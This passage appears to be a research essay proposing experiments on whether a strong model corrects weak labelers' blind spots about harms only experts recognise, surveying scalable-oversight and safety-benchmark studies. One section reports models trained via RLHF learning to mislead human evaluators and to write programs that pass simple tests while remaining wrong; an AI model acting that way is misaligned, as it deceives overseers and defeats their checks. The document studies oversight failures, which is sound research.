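# When Only Experts Can See the Harm: Testing Whether a Strong Model Corrects Weak Harmlessness Labels

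## Background: judging harm with labels from someone who knows less

Developers usually teach language models to refuse harmful requests by training them on labels. A person or a smaller model provides these labels by reading a request, or an answer to one, and marking it harmful or permissible. This method works only as far as the labeler can recognize the harm. For example, a request might ask for help with one step of a laboratory preparation. The wording is dry, the substance appears under its systematic name, and the sender could be a student writing up a practical. A labeler without training in chemistry would mark the request permissible, but a chemist would recognize that the substance belongs to the highest hazard class in the safety codes and refuse to help.

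Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 such requests in *SoSBench*, covering chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They started from terms that regulators list as hazardous and added synonyms, formulas and trade names, so a reader often needs specialist knowledge to see what a request is about. Many of the 26 models they tested complied. DeepSeek-R1 gave policy-violating answers to 84.9% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. These rates do not show whether a model missed the danger or recognized it and answered anyway, and the two failures need different fixes.

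Now suppose the model being trained has learned far more chemistry than its labeler and could identify the substance if asked. Its training labels still mark requests like this as permissible. Will the model judge a new one by those labels or by the chemistry it has learned?

The weak labeler is the person or smaller model that labels the requests and knows less than the model in training, which is called the strong student. An expert-only harm is a request or answer whose danger only specialist knowledge reveals. The expert label is the judgment of qualified specialists, and it is the standard of correctness. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training) on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. In the same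 sense, a student knows what a chemist knows if that much help is enough for it to give the right verdict.

### How labels reach a model

Harmlessness labels are used in training in several ways. The simplest is to train a classifier, a separate filter that sorts requests into safe and unsafe before the assistant answers. Some filters rely partly on word counts. For example, the 2026 paper *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* scores each word by how one-sidedly it occurs in safe or unsafe contexts, and uses the score to increase the penalty when the classifier gets that word wrong. If a lay labeler has labeled every request containing some technical name as safe, the name looks like a near-perfect sign of safety, and training penalizes the classifier more heavily for treating it as a warning.

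Labels can also affect the assistant through a reward model, which scores answers during training. People compare two or more answers to the same request, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Labeling errors carry over to the assistant. A full and accurate answer looks better than a refusal to a labeler who sees nothing wrong with the chemistry request, so the reward model learns that ranking and the assistant learns to answer. Developers can instead skip the reward model and fine-tune the assistant directly on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer.

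The labeler does not have to be human. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges for reinforcement learning, uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as one of its judges. The prompt instructs the model to act as a content-safety annotator and answer yes or no on whether an answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm.

Labelers now often know less than the model they help to train. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models with human experts on WMDP-Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical hazards. The expert baseline is 43.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%. The test measures recall, and judging whether a request is dangerous takes more than recall. But if the models outscore experts on recall, their lead over the typical annotator is even larger.

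Researchers ran into this problem earlier when collecting their own data. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers and rated how well they had succeeded. Evaluating some of the attacks took domain expertise, and the researchers were not sure that the crowdworkers had it. The two annotators for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) were doctoral researchers in computer science, yet one of them did not know certain obscure harmful terms. The two agreed to label an answer non-harmful if it was ambiguous out of context. The guidelines in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) tell annotators to weigh implicit as well as explicit safety concerns, but annotators can do this only if they recognize the implicit ones.

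### Weak-to-strong generalization

The standard framework for this situation comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. No such models existed to test, so they replaced the human with a small model and measured how a large model performed after training on the small model's labels.

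The experiment compares three models. The first is the weak labeler, a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on correct labels. They run it on examples it has not seen, and its predictions, mistakes included, become the weak labels. The second is the strong student, a large pretrained model that they fine-tune on those weak labels alone. The third supplies the upper limit: the same large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

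PGR = (student − weak labeler) / (strong ceiling − weak labeler)

If the labeler scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its labeler, 1 if the wrong labels did not lower the student's score, and negative if the student scores below the labeler.

It is not obvious why the PGR should ever exceed 0, since the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the labels, errors included, and a large model has ample capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues reasoned that it might, because a pretrained model already represents many of the distinctions people care about. The labels then only have to indicate which task is meant, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

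Their students came from the GPT-4 family, across seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. With plain fine-tuning, students almost always beat their labelers, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment among other things, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak labelers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles it was close to zero with the smallest labelers and could pass 40% when labeler and student were close in size. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. (An extra term in the training loss, which favors the student's own confident predictions, improved the language results considerably.)

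These figures are now out of date. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents found a method with a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, where two researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. However, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain when the company tried the agents' approach on its production model Claude Sonnet 4. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi filtered out unreliable weak labels and brought students close to the level of training on correct labels in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes partial recovery as typical.

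It is hard to say which of the 2023 results is the better guide to harmlessness labels. A yes-or-no verdict on a request has the same form as the language tasks, where recovery was good, but harmlessness judgments are also used to train reward models, where recovery was poor. Burns and colleagues named safety classification as a case where nobody could say how a student would generalize to behavior its supervisors cannot judge.

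### Sandwiching

In their experiments the weak labeler is a small model, and its mistakes may not resemble those of a person who has never studied chemistry. An older proposal, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), uses people instead. Cotra started from the example of health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, yet by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and looking for a way to help the first group reproduce the judgments of the second. In one version, experts in economics or physics first train a model to answer questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field then try to match that result. In a reply to a comment on the post,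 Cotra endorsed the strict condition that no data from the experts may enter the training.

Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then evaluate the model and compare it with one aligned under their own supervision, which serves as the strong ceiling. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision method and start again.

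Their first experiment was simpler and involved no training. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story under a five-minute limit, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. In each group of five, the researchers excluded one participant who did too well unaided. The one excluded from the exam group scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four, and beat the model's best result. A similar test therefore has to check what its labelers know, because some laypeople know too much to serve as weak labelers.

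The harmlessness case fits this design with two differences. First, participants in a sandwiching study can question the model and check its answers for inconsistencies, whereas here the weak labeler only labels, as most annotators do, and the student has to make up for the missing knowledge without help. Second, the experts' advantage over models has shrunk since 2021. When models outscore specialists on a written test of chemical hazards, the reason to treat specialists as the standard is their judgment of what a request would enable, more than their recall of facts.

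### Why expert-only harm is a hard test

Training tolerates a good deal of random label error, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. In the chemistry case they can't cancel, because the lay labeler's errors all consist of calling harmful requests "permissible". The errors also all fall on one recognizable kind of request. This is a blind spot, a kind of case that the labeler gets wrong systematically rather than by chance, and the student can learn a systematic error more easily than random ones.

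Checks on annotation quality would probably miss it too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That filter catches people who contradict themselves, but a labeler who has never heard of the substance will label the request harmless every time, even when it is reworded, and so will appear reliable.

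Theory gives some reason for concern. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified model that a well-pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's bias. The proof assumes that the supervisor's guidance is better than random guessing. A lay labeler may meet that condition across all requests, but it does worse than random guessing on harms that only an expert can see. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show for linear students that the supervisor's overall error rate does not determine the student's error. In one example, the weak supervisors have the same average error in two situations, but the student's error is twice as large in one as in the other. This happens because the student filters out the errors it cannot represent and inherits the rest. A large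 language model can easily represent the pattern "requests with this sort of technical vocabulary are fine", so it may inherit that error from a lay labeler.

A strong model may copy a human labeler even more easily than it copies a small model, because pretraining prepares it to predict what people will think and say, including how someone who knows no chemistry would judge a dry technical question. Burns and colleagues warned that their set-up could make the student look better than it would with human labels, since pretraining does not prepare a large model to imitate a small one.

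Because expert-only harms are rare, a student can score well without catching any of them. Imagine a test set of 1,000 requests, 10 of them expert-only harms. The weak labeler passes all 10 and errs on 100 of the others, for an accuracy of 89%. The strong ceiling catches all 10 and errs on 10 ordinary requests, for an accuracy of 99%. A student that errs on the same 10 ordinary requests and passes all 10 expert-only harms scores 98%. Its PGR is 9/10, which is excellent by the field's standards, but it has corrected none of the errors that matter most. Average accuracy weights every request equally, even though one of those 10 answers could do more damage than all the ordinary mistakes together.

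### Possible outcomes

The student may flag a harm that only experts can see, even though its training labels marked such cases permissible. This is called override, and it is what a developer would hope for. Or the student may repeat the labeler's error on cases it knew enough to judge correctly, which is called copying. Mistakes by a student that never knew the relevant chemistry don't count as copying, because they don't show the relative influence of labels and knowledge.

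When a student copies, training may have erased its knowledge of the harm or made it hard to recover. The student may also still have unused knowledge, which is information about the harm that no longer affects its verdict but that researchers can still read from its internal states, for example with a probe (a simple classifier trained on those states). Both kinds of student pass the request, so their verdicts don't distinguish them.

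A student that learns from the wrong labels to help with one kind of dangerous request could also become more permissive about others, including some that any layperson would recognize as harmful. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow area leads to broad harmful behavior. A student can both copy the labels and become more permissive elsewhere, and its response to the labels may vary by field. For example, it might override them in medicine and copy them in chemistry.

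## Choosing the requests, the labeler and the student

A request can reveal an override only if experts agree that it is harmful, the weak labeler marks it permissible, and the student knows enough to recognize the danger. Otherwise the student's verdict has other explanations. For example, if the labeler would also have flagged the request, a student that flags it may be following its labels.

### Where the danger hides

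Sometimes the danger lies in an obscure technical term. For example, a user might ask how to purify a compound and give only its systematic name, which a chemist would recognize as a controlled drug. The test pairs this request with a benign twin, a harmless request that looks the same to a layperson. Here the twin has the same wording but uses the systematic name of a food flavoring.

A harmless-looking step in a dangerous process is harder to spot. For example, a user asks how to improve the yield of a routine reaction. The vocabulary is ordinary and the product is harmless in itself, but a specialist knows that it is mainly used to make a chemical weapon. The twin is the same question about a product mainly used to make paint.

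In other cases the danger is an effect on a person that only a specialist would foresee. A patient asks for a daily schedule for two remedies that are each safe alone, but a pharmacist knows that the combination is dangerous. In the twin, the two remedies don't interact. Manipulation is another example. A man wants help writing affectionate messages that tell his elderly aunt not to trouble her lawyer or her old friends with money matters because he'll handle everything. A layperson may see a considerate nephew, but a specialist in elder abuse would notice that he is isolating her from everyone who might object. In the twin, he offers the same help but suggests that she go over the papers with her lawyer.

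These cases need separate scores. A labeler with a search engine could identify the drug in seconds, but searching for the routine reaction would turn up only ordinary chemistry, and no search would reveal what the nephew is planning. The right response also differs, since the patient means no harm and needs a warning more than a refusal.

Without twins, a student could catch every harm by flagging anything that contains technical vocabulary. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of models on biology prompts, shows how misleading a bare refusal rate can be. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but hardly distinguished between risky and less risky prompts. Grok 4.20 distinguished between them better than Claude Opus 4.7 did, while refusing about half as often. The measure behind this comparison is Youden's J, which for twins works out as:

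J = share of harmful requests flagged − share of benign twins flagged

A student that flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and 85 of their 100 twins has a J of only 0.05.

Twins come in two forms, and *SafeMol* (2026), a project on safety training for models that work with molecules, uses both. One form keeps the instruction and swaps a hazardous molecule for a benign one. The other keeps the hazardous molecule and changes the task to a legitimate one, which shows whether the model reacts to the molecule alone. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chemical safety filter around the same distinction between molecule and task in *ChemGuard-MS*. The filter allows any request to describe a compound or to protect people from it, and checks the evidence on the compound only when the request is to make, alter or obtain it.

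Some ready-made twins are too easy to test specialist knowledge. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes 600 harmless questions that reuse the alarming words of harmful ones but change the purpose to defense, detection or emergency response. These are useful for catching a model that refuses too much, but a layperson can recognize the protective purpose from the wording. To test specialist knowledge, the twin should differ from the harmful request only in a fact that the labeler doesn't know.

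### Existing collections

SoSBench is the obvious place to start, with 500 requests in each of six sciences. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to write new requests from old ones, and instructed it to make each one look innocuous to a general reader but be recognizably harmful to an expert, which is very nearly the definition of expert-only harm.

The requests only partly fit that description. The team had GPT-4.1 rate how hard they were to understand, and it rated 28.0% as naming the hazard in plain language, 62.2% as using domain terms, formulas or codes, and 9.8% as requiring professional knowledge. These ratings concern the hazardous term, and a reader who misses the term may still notice the request's purpose. The earliest requests came partly from templates in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions, and 37.1% of the final set ask for what GPT-4.1 classed as "misuse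 writing". A researcher would therefore have to show each request to laypeople and drop those they flag.

The team's filtering of the requests causes a less visible problem. Three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered the candidate requests, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 checked their answers. If no small model gave a harmful answer to any request about a given term, the term was a candidate for exclusion. The collection therefore favors requests that small models handle badly, and a small model used as the weak labeler may look worse on it than on fresh requests. The filter also depends on Llama Guard detecting the harm in the answers, so it may have removed harms too obscure for an 8-billion-parameter classifier, which are the ones this test needs most.

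Some models did better than DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 in the same SoSBench evaluation. GPT-5 violated the policy on 20.4% of requests overall, but on 41.8% of those in pharmacology. Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode enabled, violated it on 10.6% of requests. The judge also counted hazardous content in visible reasoning, which can raise the violation rate of a model like DeepSeek-R1 that displays its reasoning.

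MedHarm is a newer collection for medicine. To build it, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, had language models draft queries, then removed those that were implausible, low-risk or too explicit and rewrote the rest to sound like real clinical questions. The collection has 1,100 queries in ten categories, each with a note on the expected safe behavior, such as refusal or a cautious redirection. Recent commercial models rarely gave unsafe answers: 0.2% for GPT-5.3, 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3.

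However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the queries. If such a small model refuses nearly all of them, most are probably not hidden harms, and categories such as sexual assault and covert poisoning suggest the same. The 110 queries on drug interactions look more promising, because drug interactions come first in the list of weak areas for GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and match the example of the two remedies.

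Harmless-looking steps are easiest to find in SciHazard, which has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines. Li, Xiong and colleagues criticize earlier collections for inserting the names of hazardous substances into templates. They instead combined each regulated substance with a stage of misuse, from acquisition to dissemination, and a technical obstacle at that stage. For fields that don't involve such substances, like psychology and law, they started from destructive scenarios, and the resulting questions could supply some cases of manipulation.

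A test set can also be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets overstate the performance of methods for getting accurate judgments from a model without reliable human labels. In those datasets, true and false cases are equally common, every question has an answer, and no other feature is more salient than the truth, where salience is how readily a model uses a concept without being taught to. They built harder datasets, including one in which 99% or even 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands and another that mixed political claims with no right answer into mathematics problems. No method did reliably well on them.

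For harmlessness labels, this suggests keeping harms that only experts can see rare in the training data, as they are in practice, but including enough in the test set to measure. It also suggests keeping some requests that even experts can't settle.

### Making the expert labels

In chemistry, experts can start from official lists. Jiang and colleagues took their chemical terms from a fire-safety standard and kept only substances in its highest hazard class. Anyone can check a substance's hazard class, but the class alone doesn't determine whether a request about that substance is harmful. Lists also change. Shao and colleagues tested their filter on 82 compounds that US regulators had put under control only after 2016. The student can't have learned about a listing that is newer than its training text, so each label needs a date.

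Judging what an answer would enable takes much longer than checking a list. For *SciHazard*, three doctoral candidates with expertise in the field independently rated answers to 173 high-risk questions. They checked each answer's facts, worked out what someone could do with it, and scored it. Each item took 1.47 hours on average, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. At that pace, 500 items would take 735 hours, excluding review.

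Even so, the experts' overall harm scores agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.568. The experts weighed detail and severity differently. One might score a detailed procedure with minor consequences as more harmful than a vague account of something catastrophic, while another might score it as less harmful. When they scored separately how usable an answer was and how much danger it added to what is publicly available, alpha rose to 0.811 for usability and 0.768 for added danger. Alpha for a composite of the two scores was 0.832.

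The same approach should help with dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts can score separately how usable a full answer would be, what it would add and how serious the consequences could be. The researchers can then combine the scores by a rule they fixed beforehand. Experts may still agree less than in *SciHazard*, because they see only the request and have to imagine the answer. If they disagree about who is asking, the researchers can add the missing context to the request and have them judge it again.

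The experts will still disagree about some requests. It is better to report these separately and score overrides only where the experts agree than to settle disputes by majority vote, because a student that departs from a two-to-one verdict may be agreeing with the third expert. A good student should be less confident on the disputed requests. The report should also give the number of disputed requests, since leaving them out makes the test easier than real use.

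Using strong models to write the "expert" labels saves time but is risky for this test. If the student resembles those models, it will tend to share their mistakes, and those mistakes will be scored as correct. *SciHazard* used models for most of its labeling. Three strong models set the hazard levels of its questions by majority vote, and human experts stepped in only for ties and refusals.

Manipulation has no official list to start from, and experts in related fields disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. Although the psychiatrists had similar training and shared a rubric, their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and on one factor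 their agreement was worse than chance.

More raters would not have solved this. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Each approach was coherent, but the average scores matched none of them. The study was about therapeutic responses, not manipulation, but much of the difficulty applies to both. The harm may take months to appear, and it depends on facts about the person that aren't in the text.

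*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines persuasion and manipulation together, as a significant shift in opinion, especially one achieved by opaque or unfair means and often against the person's interests. Its experiments compare people's opinions on a ten-point scale before and after a conversation with a model. Measuring this effect doesn't settle the matter either, because a good argument can change opinions as much as a trick can. It therefore makes sense to keep only the clearest cases of manipulation, such as the aunt whose nephew is steering her away from every adviser, and to score the student against each specialist separately. Evidence of copying will still be weaker here than in chemistry, because some competent specialist may share the student's view.

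### Checking that the labeler misses the harm

There is little direct evidence on how laypeople and experts differ in judging safety. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all the chatbots favorably and about equally. This is what we would expect if laypeople had a blind spot, but the groups were small, and rating an answer favorably is not the same as judging it safe.

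A labeler, like a student, can have high accuracy and still miss harmful answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians examined 888 answers from four chatbots and judged 5% to 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. A labeler who approved every answer would be right 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the chatbot, but would miss every unsafe one.

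Labelers also make mistakes on ordinary material, so the blind spot has to be distinguishable from those mistakes. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators agreed with the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time, and 72.6% of the time on responses written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe. These annotators could see the risk category and the relevant rule, which an ordinary labeler might not have. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of a standard safety dataset. An error rate of 20% on specialist requests would therefore be unremarkable, but a rate of 90%, with every error toward "permissible", would be a blind spot.

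The same caution applies to claims about the share of a labeler's errors that lie outside its expertise, which can be interpreted only alongside the share of requests that lie outside it. Suppose 40% of a labeler's errors concern specialist chemistry. If chemistry also makes up 40% of the requests, the labeler does no worse there than elsewhere. If it makes up 5%, the error rate in chemistry is about 13 times the rate on everything else.

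A simple check is to give the labeler a mixture of expert-only harms, their benign twins, and harms of similar severity that any layperson would recognize. A suitable labeler flags most of the recognizable harms but flags the expert-only harms no more often than their twins, so J is high for recognizable harms and close to zero for expert-only ones. A labeler who misses both kinds of harm through carelessness, or who flags everything technical out of suspicion, is unsuitable because the test needs someone who misses harms specifically for lack of expertise.

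When people label answers instead of requests, their error rate can change during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning with a reward that imitated human approval. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs by 18.3 percentage points.

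In the programming task, for example, the evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were still wrong.

These evaluators were experienced readers and programmers who lacked time, not specialist knowledge, and they judged correctness rather than harm. The result therefore doesn't measure how often laypeople miss harms that only experts can see. It does show that a check on the original model's answers can stop being valid after training, so researchers who use a reward model should repeat the check on the trained student's answers. A fixed set of requests avoids this problem.

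### Checking that the student knows

How often a model refuses harmful questions does not reliably show how much it knows. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* measured knowledge and refusal separately in 2025, and the two often diverged. For five of the models it tested, the table gives the percentage score on WMDP-Chemistry, the knowledge test, and, in the last column, the percentage of explicitly harmful chemistry questions the model refused.

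| Model | Knowledge of chemical hazards | Predicting whether a molecule is toxic | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4 | 60.2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9 | 61.7 | 18.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.8 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.5 | 50.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 47.5 | 92.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest knowledge score of all the models tested and refused the most, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score and refused almost nothing. Using refusals as a measure of knowledge would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

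The middle column shows why a general knowledge test is not enough. No model scored above 62.9% on predicting molecular toxicity, so a model can do well on multiple-choice questions about chemical hazards and still misjudge an unfamiliar molecule. The gap between knowledge and prediction was smaller in biology, where o4-mini predicted whether proteins were toxic with 91.0% accuracy. The student's knowledge therefore needs to be checked in each field and, where possible, on each request.

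Jiang and colleagues tried a quick version of this by asking five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the terms in SoSBench. The models mostly answered yes, and the team concluded that most safe responses came from safety training and only a few from lack of knowledge. But a model can answer yes about a term it has confused with another. A better check is to ask for the fact itself and grade the answer.

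The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. Shao and colleagues asked eight models about four listed precursors, substances used to make controlled ones. When asked only what the compound was, the models mentioned its precursor status in 4 of 64 answers. When asked directly about precursor status, they affirmed it in 44 of 64, but only 7 of the 64 answers cited a regulatory framework that fitted the compound. A general question can therefore miss knowledge that the model doesn't volunteer, while a direct question can hint at the answer. Because all four compounds were precursors, a model that always said yes would have answered correctly every time. Asking the same question about the benign twin exposes that kind of guessing.

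Their larger audit confirms that knowing about a compound's risks and refusing to help with it are separate. In 2026 they asked 22 models to identify each of 100 risky compounds and, in a separate task, to help make or obtain it. Models gave substantive help in 73.2% of cases where they mentioned the compound's legal status in the identification task, and in 77.8% where they did not. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Kimi K2.6 mentioned legal status in 85% of its identifications and helped in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned it in 81% and helped in only 10%.

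Some students will refuse the knowledge questions too. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones. The refusals carry some information, but a refusal doesn't show that the model examined the sequence and found it hazardous. The measured detection rate differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether the researchers excluded refusals or counted them as detections. A test of the student's knowledge should count refusals separately.

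Researchers can question the student before it sees any weak labels, using a fresh conversation for each item. They first ask what the term or procedure is, then whether it is hazardous and why, and then repeat both questions for the twin. The student counts as understanding a request only if it answers correctly for both the request and its twin.

A second check follows the standard that Bowman and colleagues set for capability. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the student on expert labels for other requests and see whether it then flags the test request. The training requests must involve different substances from the test request, or the fine-tuning may teach the copy facts that the student is supposed to know already. If the student answers the questions correctly but the copy still passes the request, the student may know the fact without connecting it to a judgment about harm. Such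 requests belong in a separate group, because a student that passes them is not clearly copying the weak labels.

### Which labeler and which student

Laypeople are the most realistic labelers because their blind spots are genuine. They are also expensive, and their knowledge is uneven. Some will know too much chemistry, and others will look things up. Researchers can screen them with a short knowledge test and have them work without a search engine.

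A small model is cheap and consistent, and it allows comparison with earlier weak-to-strong experiments. But it may be too good at chemistry to stand in for a layperson. In the 2025 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.7% on WMDP-Chemistry and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2%. Both beat the expert baseline, although that baseline comes from only two experts working without references. When such a model passes a harmful request, it may well have failed to use the relevant fact, rather than lacking it as a layperson would.

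The third option is a model trained without specialist text. In principle it gives the cleanest comparison, because two labelers can be identical except for the missing knowledge. Removing the knowledge after training is difficult, though. Jiang and colleagues tested two models after unlearning, which is training meant to erase chosen knowledge, in this case hazardous material including biology and chemistry. One model's violation rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology, but only from 67.0% to 65.8% in chemistry. The other model's rate in chemistry rose slightly. These figures measure harmful answers and not recognition of harm, but they give little reason to trust unlearning to produce a blind spot in chemistry. Leaving specialist text out of pretraining should work better, but it requires training a model from scratch.

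Laypeople are the best labelers for the main experiment when the question is about human labels. If researchers can't afford enough of these labels, they can train a small model to imitate the laypeople's verdicts and use it to label the rest, as long as it passes the same check with hidden harms, recognizable harms and twins. A model trained without specialist text is more useful in a follow-up experiment that tests whether missing knowledge alone explains the result.

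The student's earlier training matters as well as its knowledge. If it has already learned to refuse dangerous chemistry, a correct flag may come from that training rather than from the weak labels. A pretrained model without safety training avoids this problem. Specialist models have useful knowledge but can be much less safe than general ones to begin with. On MedHarm, Li, Sun and colleagues found that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of queries, against 1.6% for the general version. Whichever student the researchers choose, they should record its verdict on every test request before training so that they can see what the weak labels changed.

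These checks eliminate many requests. Suppose researchers begin with 500 candidates. If the experts agree that 70% are harmful, the labeler misses 80% of those, and the student understands 60% of the ones it missed, 168 requests remain. Splitting them evenly across four fields leaves 42 per field, so an override rate near 50% in any one field would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Showing that a student overrides its labels in medicine but copies them in chemistry would require a large difference between the fields or a much larger set of candidates.

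## Training the student and scoring the result

The researchers keep the surviving requests for testing. The training set is separate and larger, and it covers the same fields but different substances, remedies and schemes, so that the student can't pass the test by remembering a label. Both the weak labeler and the experts label the training set. The researchers then prepare five versions of the same student, which differ only in their training labels, and ask each for a verdict on every test request and its benign twin.

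### Five versions of the student

The researchers leave one version of the student untrained. They describe the task to it in a prompt, perhaps with a few correctly labeled examples of ordinary requests, and record its verdicts. These show how the student answers without the labeler's influence. But a poor score is hard to interpret, because a pretrained model may contain the relevant knowledge and still handle the prompt badly. When Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks, prompting gave poor results for most model sizes. Only the largest models, given five correct examples, came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of the tasks.

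The expert-label version trains on the experts' verdicts and provides the strong ceiling. If even this version passes a harmful test request, the miss is not evidence about the weak labels.

The weak-label version trains on the weak labeler's verdicts on the same requests, and the experiment is meant to explain its behavior. How far it scores below the ceiling shows the total effect of the labeler's mistakes. Comparing it with the untrained version shows what training changed. If the untrained student flagged a harm that the weak-label version passes, training reversed a correct verdict.

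The random-error version tests whether it matters where the labeler's mistakes fall, or only how many there are. The researchers start from the expert labels and randomly flip as many as the labeler got wrong. Burns and colleagues built labels this way for their language tasks. Suppose the labeler is wrong on 585 of 10,000 training requests, including 90 of the 100 expert-only harms among them. If the 585 errors are instead spread at random, only about 6 of those 100 harms get a wrong label. So when the random-error version flags a harm that the weak-label version passes, the labeler's blind spot is the likely cause.

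Random flips also change the direction of the errors. The labeler marks harmful requests as permissible, whereas random flips will often mark harmless requests as harmful, since most requests are harmless. Such labels could make the student more likely to judge any request harmful. The researchers can avoid this by matching the labeler's number of errors in each direction.

The removed-cases version also trains on the weak labels, but only after the researchers replace the expert-only harms with ordinary requests. It distinguishes two explanations for why a student with the relevant chemistry knowledge still passes the harmful request. The wrong labels may have suppressed that knowledge by rewarding the student for passing such requests, or learning the labels may never have required that knowledge. A student can learn to flag bomb threats and racist abuse without using any chemistry, and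 it may then classify every request by the features that laypeople notice. If the removed-cases version flags the harm and the weak-label version doesn't, the wrong labels caused the failure. If both pass it and the expert-label version flags it, the student needed labels that depend on chemistry.

The benign twins complicate this comparison because a training set without expert-only harms may still contain many harmless technical requests, which the labeler correctly marks permissible. The student could learn from these alone that technical requests are fine. Training a second copy without either the expert-only harms or the harmless technical requests would help test this. If only that copy flags the harms, correct labels on harmless requests were enough to mislead the student.

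In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students only on easy examples with correct labels, then tested them on hard ones. In chess, students trained on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than the same models without training, and sometimes did slightly worse. On language tasks, large models often did well after training on easy examples, although harder examples generally helped. A removed-cases student could therefore fail even if it never saw a wrong label about chemistry. This student is also only a diagnostic, because a developer who could find the expert-only harms to remove them could correct their labels instead.

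### Running the training

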